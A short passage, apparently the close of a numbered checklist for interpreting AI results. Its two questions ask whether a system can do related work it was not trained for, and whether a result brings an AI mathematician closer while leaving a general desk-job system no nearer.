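7. Can the same system do related work that nobody trained it for? Success there is harder to explain without general ability.
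8. Which event is the forecast about? The result may bring an AI mathematician much closer and leave a system that can do every desk job almost as far away as before.
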